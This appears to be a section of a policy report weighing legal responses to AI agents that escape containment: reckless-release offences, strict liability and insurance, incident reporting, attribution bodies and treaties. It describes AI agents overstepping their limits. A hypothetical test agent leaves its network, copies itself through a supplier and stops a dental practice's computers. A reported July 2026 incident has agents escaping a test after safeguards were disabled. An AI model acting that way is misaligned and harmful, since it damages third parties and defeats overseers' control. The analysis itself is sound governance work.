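- **The test agent.** A company's agent leaves a test network without being told to, copies itself through a supplier's servers and stops the computers at a dental practice.

### Why existing law might be enough

A 2025 expert panel led by the Lieber Institute concluded that AI may not change how the law of armed conflict applies, though it makes a state's duties harder to carry out. The panel saw AI mainly as a difference of degree, whereas cyber operations had raised new kinds of legal question when they first appeared. It thought the main uncertainty was whether states would plan for machine error early enough and monitor their systems for unintended behaviour. Among other things, it suggested writing compliance with the law of armed conflict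 into procurement rules, because private companies build most of this technology and generally pay little attention to that law.

Haataja likewise finds no new legal issues in offensive operations, because agents are tools and whether an operation is lawful depends on its effects. A tool that automatically strikes back at an attacker's computers in another country is a harder case, because the tool itself would have to make complex legal and factual judgements.

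This argument works fairly well for the military worm. The army is a state organ, and most states would accept that shutting down foreign hospitals can breach sovereignty even if nobody intended it. The victim lacks proof and leverage, and a new treaty would not automatically provide either. Russia paid no compensation for NotPetya, and the governments that blamed it barely tried to use existing rules.

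Haataja assumes that states generally know the effects of an offensive tool in advance and can design it to be lawful. That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because in the 2026 experiments an adaptive worm took different routes through the same kind of network each time. The existing rules still apply to such a worm, but the outcome depends more on what its users could have foreseen.

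### Where it falls short

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) make the opposite case in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper about agents that defend power grids. They argue that agents undermine the foundations of the current rules, because sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. Their central example is a system that has to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds, before anyone could approve the decision.

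That goes too far. A state can breach another's sovereignty without intending to, and legal attribution depends on whether people were acting for the state when they deployed the agent. Yazdinejad and colleagues make a stronger case about responsibility within a company or utility. Designers, vendors, operators and owners may each have made part of the decision beforehand, with none of them deciding when the agent acted.

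Intent matters in criminal law. US federal prosecutors would struggle to charge the company in the test-agent case because nobody there meant to enter the supplier's computers. The dental practice could sue for negligence, but might recover little if it lost only income.

Another weakness is that states have said nothing about the intrusions of 2026, so customary law has not changed. A government could address this without a treaty by publishing its view of what a state must do when a company's agent escapes from its territory.

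The gang's conduct in the criminal worm case is already illegal almost everywhere, so another ban would not help the clinics. To help them, a new rule would have to place duties on someone it could be enforced against, such as the model's developer or the companies that host infected servers.

### Should careless release be a crime?

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Mishcon de Reya asked whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. A US Senate bill backed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that this would give companies more reason to prevent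 attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

An offence of reckless release would remove the main obstacle in the test-agent case, which is the need to prove that somebody wanted the agent to enter another company's computers. Prosecutors would instead have to prove that somebody knew of a serious risk that it would and unjustifiably ignored that risk. Records of earlier escapes, unanswered alerts and disabled safeguards would become important evidence.

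A negligence offence would be easier to prove, since the prosecution would need to show only that a reasonable company would have recognised the risk. But it might also punish engineers for honest mistakes when nobody has yet settled how to contain these agents. Recklessness seems the fairer standard for a crime punishable by prison.

Either version could apply to people who are trying to improve security. Mishcon de Reya warn that hacking laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive intrusions, and that defenders cannot count on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. If the law simply exempted defenders, criminals could pose as them. Companies might also run fewer hacking tests if a failed test could lead to prosecution, and would then know less about what their models can do. A legal defence for companies that followed a recognised containment standard would reduce this risk, but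 somebody would first have to write a good standard.

Legislators would also have to decide whether "release" includes publishing a model's weights. If it does, a developer might commit a crime by publishing a general-purpose model that a stranger later turns into a worm. Otherwise, the offence would add almost nothing in the case of the criminal worm. The offence would also do little about the military worm, since foreign officers rarely come before the victim's courts, as with those charged over NotPetya.

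### Should someone pay without proof of fault?

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes extending it to the development and use of certain advanced AI systems and requiring insurance. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, makes the more modest recommendation that the US government clarify what counts as reasonable care and who is liable for cyber harm from advanced AI.

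Strict liability would change the incentives in the earlier example of a test network, where a $2 million seal could prevent $100 million of damage. Under negligence law, the victims have to show that the company should have known the chance of escape was high enough to justify the expense. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage from an escape even if they can't show this, so it has a financial reason to estimate that chance accurately and act on it.

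That incentive weakens if the company cannot afford to pay. Suppose the chance of escape is one in 20 and the company has only $10 million:

- The expected damage is $100 million × 1/20 = $5 million.
- The company's expected payment is $10 million × 1/20 = $500,000.

Spending $2 million on the seal would benefit society but not the company's owners. If the law required $100 million of insurance, a risk-based premium for an unsealed network would be at least $5 million. If sealing cut the chance of damage to one in 1,000, the expected damage would fall to $100,000, and the company could save far more on its premium than the seal cost.

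However, insurers would need to know those probabilities, and they have little experience of escaped agents. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance to argue against relying too heavily on this approach. A worm could also cause far more damage than any one policy covers, given how much NotPetya cost Merck alone. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring each reactor operator to buy insurance and all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

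Weil would also let courts award additional damages in smaller cases where a company had risked a disaster too large for anyone to insure. This might cover near misses like the Hugging Face intrusion. Applying the rule would be difficult because a court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened.

Under strict liability, the dental practice in the test-agent case would not have to prove carelessness. It would still have to trace the worm to the company. A new statute would also have to make lost income compensable, because otherwise strict liability would not cover many of a worm's victims.

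Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent is useless against a gang nobody can find. Making the model's developer liable would give the clinics someone to sue, but the developer may be abroad or a small research group, and did not choose the victims. Developer liability would also discourage people from publishing models that hospitals and security teams can run themselves, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

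A compensation fund might suit the clinics better. International funds already compensate victims of some oil spills when the shipowner cannot, using contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. A levy on large AI companies could finance a similar fund, though companies with closed models would object to paying for the misuse of models that others published.

### What is Congress considering?

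Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits, not new regulations, to keep AI safe, and that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this approach leads directly to a dispute about who should bear the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes a liability exemption, but rejecting it does little for a victim who cannot win under the current rules.

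Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new regulations put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

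Senate leaders were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. The table lists the proposals most relevant to escaped agents.

| Proposal | Main sponsors or negotiators | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
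| Federal framework | Obernolte and Trahan | Override state AI laws for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Require incident reports and the ability to shut models down | Unveiled, July 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Require design against catastrophic risks and override state AI laws | No published text by 14 September 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hawley and Murphy | Create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
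| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

None of these is known to have become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

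The CLAIM Act seems closest to what the dental practice needs, because it concerns people who have no contract with the developer. The Senate duty of care might not help the practice, because it is aimed at catastrophic risks. Senator Ted Cruz has described his work on it in terms of biological and nuclear threats. The duty also concerns how companies design their products, and the agent in a company's test may be a research model that nobody sells.

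The proposals to override state laws could matter as much as the new liability rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Most negligence claims arise under state law, and California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them, the effect could resemble the exemption Bessent opposes. Companies reasonably object to complying with 50 different sets of rules, but Congress could standardise safety requirements without restricting ordinary claims for damages.

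The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and to models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, because in the July incident OpenAI disabled its safeguards and failed to contain its test. The company could already shut down its agents but did not realise in time that it needed to. Klonick would rather see compulsory incident reports, independent audits, liability to third parties and security standards for internal tests.

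The bill's reporting duty could still be useful, and a tested shutdown procedure would limit the damage once a company noticed an escape. But neither would stop a worm that had installed an open-weight model on other people's computers.

### Would reporting, logs and identifiers help?

Some reporting duties already exist, but they fit self-propagating code poorly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien conclude that the July intrusion probably fell below the thresholds of both laws and of a similar one in Illinois. Even for a reportable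 incident, a developer would have to submit little more than a summary.

The deadlines also matter. If the number of machines infected by a worm doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold within a 15-day deadline but only double within a 72-hour one.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. This wording comes closer to covering a release that nobody ordered than the California definition does. It is less clear how far the duty applies to a research model that a company has never put on the European market.

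Covino and colleagues propose standard reports, with clear deadlines and recipients, for incidents involving models that companies use internally. Companies may object that these reports would reveal trade secrets and security flaws, though keeping them confidential would address much of that concern. They may also object that a low threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. To limit such cases, the threshold could be any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer or any copy installed outside the test environment, whether or not it caused measurable harm.

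They also recommend verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an exchange through which model and cloud companies would share warnings. Csernatoni and Pawlak illustrate the tracing problem with an example in which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 agents each. An identifier could connect an agent's actions to the company or person who runs it.

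A worm that breaks in with a stolen password, however, does not need to present an identifier. OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through someone else's account, so an identifier tied to that account might have pointed to an innocent person. Identifiers would be most useful for telling legitimate agents from unknown ones, but a hospital that refused unidentified agents would still need to protect its passwords.

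Logs are more useful in the test-agent case than against a criminal, who would switch them off, or an army, which would keep them secret. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that people must be able to reconstruct a system's decisions afterwards when it acts too fast for them to follow. A company should therefore record what its agents do and keep the record where the agents cannot change it. Such logs could help the dental practice prove where its infection came from.

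### Could an independent body name the culprit?

The RAND study *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposes a global consortium of technical and policy experts that would investigate major cyber incidents and publish its findings. Governments would have no formal role. The consortium would work with victims who requested its help, and outsiders could check its evidence. A country that distrusts American or British intelligence might take the consortium's report more seriously than another joint statement by the two governments.

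Attribution without governments would lack much of the best evidence. Technical traces may lead to a server, but it may take intercepted messages or an informant to connect the server to an army. A treaty body could have more authority. In 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gained the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and two years later it blamed the Syrian air force for several of them. It could do this because its members had already joined a treaty banning chemical weapons and a majority voted for the new power, but no comparable cyber treaty exists.

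A consortium would help most with the military worm, where the victim needs credible proof against a state. With the criminal worm, it could help the police but could not arrest anyone. In the test-agent case, the decisive evidence would probably be in the company's logs, so a court order or a reporting duty would uncover more than an outside investigation. None of these measures would be quick enough to guide a victim's first response.

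### Should states pay for harm even if they broke no rule?

Rebecca Crootof (2018), in *International Cybertorts*, proposes that states compensate one another for significant cross-border harm from cyber operations, even operations that international law does not prohibit. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The victim state would have to show who caused the harm, but not that the operation was a use of force, an intervention or a breach of sovereignty. Crootof argues that claiming compensation would also give victims an alternative to retaliation.

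The closest precedent is a 1972 treaty on space objects, which makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

This rule would help the country whose hospitals the military worm shut down. Most states would probably accept that such serious effects breach sovereignty, but the army's government might reject sovereignty as a separate rule or plead a reasonable mistake. Neither argument would matter under Crootof's proposal. The CNAS report also calls for global norms on liability for automated cyber operations, and such norms could be a first step.

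Satellites are much easier to trace than worms, and a launch is hard to keep secret. A state that paid compensation for a worm would in effect admit to an operation it may have spent years hiding. The states with the most active cyber forces would also expect to pay most often, so they have little reason to join a compensation scheme. Allowing payment without an admission of responsibility might make the scheme more acceptable, but it would probably produce few payments if it relied on secretive states to volunteer.

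The space treaty also makes states liable for private launches, a rule that would suit AI. Under an equivalent rule, the United States would be liable if an American company's test agent disabled computers in Mexico, whether or not due diligence is legally binding. The government could then recover the money from the company, and would have a strong reason to inspect its tests. But it would also take on a potentially enormous liability for conduct it did not order, so the United States is unlikely to agree.

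### Could states ban the most dangerous uses?

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argued in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026 that autonomous cyber agents are a new kind of security threat. They want governments to establish new international norms while there is still time, according to *Cyberwar's New Frontier* from IAPS, the institute where they work. According to Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a machine-made summary of the article, their proposals include a US-Chinese ban on using autonomous agents against critical infrastructure, a duty to report serious incidents, and joint crisis procedures.

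The summary also raises the difficulty that criminals would ignore the agreement and that it will become harder to tell who launched an agent. Verification would be hard even between the two governments. Inspectors can count missiles, but a cyber unit can copy a model in minutes, and the same agent may defend a power station or attack one. A victim might be unable to tell whether a person had approved an attack, so either government could break the ban and claim that a human operator had been in charge.

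A ban on attacking infrastructure might not cover the military worm, because the army aimed at fuel depots and did not mean to reach the hospitals. To cover accidents, the agreement would have to restrict how states release such worms as well as what they target. For example, it could require each copy to stop unless it receives renewed permission.

The crisis tools may be the most useful part. Just Security warns that a runaway agent working for a government could damage unintended targets, interfere with other American operations or set off escalation to direct military confrontation. A hotline would let one government tell another that a worm had escaped and share what it knew about stopping it. The risk that the other government would suspect a trick is a reason to agree on procedures beforehand.

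Talks on autonomous weapons are further along. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

These rules probably will not cover worms. Haataja notes that states have discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate forums, and that the cyber talks have paid little attention to autonomy. US policy on autonomous weapons excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems". The Geneva talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and some lawyers deny that code is a weapon. The drafters could remove the doubt by defining an autonomous weapon by its effects, so that software which selects a target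 and causes physical damage would count. Some governments would resist, and adding the dispute over cyber operations could delay an agreement that has already taken more than a decade to start. Even the broader definition might omit a worm that only disables computers.

### Which proposal helps in which case?

| Proposal | Military worm | Criminal worm | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of reckless release | Little, as suspects are abroad | Little, as the gang is already guilty | Yes |
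| Strict liability and insurance | No, because of state immunity | Only if the developer or a fund pays | Yes, if it covers lost income |
| Compensation between states | Yes, with proof of who released it | No | Only if states answer for companies |
| Independent attribution body | Yes, if it can get evidence | Somewhat | Little |
| Agent identifiers | No | No | Somewhat |
| Protected logs | Only if the state shares them | No | Yes |
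| Incident reporting | Only if the state admits the escape | Somewhat, through victims' reports | Yes |
| US–China ban | Only if it covers accidents | No | No |
| Geneva weapons rules | Only if they cover software | No | No |

The case for new rules is strongest for the test agent. The company is identifiable, holds the evidence and can change its behaviour, yet current law may neither punish it nor make it pay for most of the damage. A reporting rule with a low threshold should come first, because it costs relatively little and the other rules depend on the facts it would reveal. A liability statute that covers economic loss would help victims more than a new criminal offence would, though a narrow offence of recklessness would be justified for companies that ignore repeated escapes.

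New rules would help with the military worm only if states accepted them and victims could prove who was responsible. Almost none of the proposals would do much about the criminal worm. Replacing default passwords and installing patches at the clinics would probably prevent more harm than any of them.
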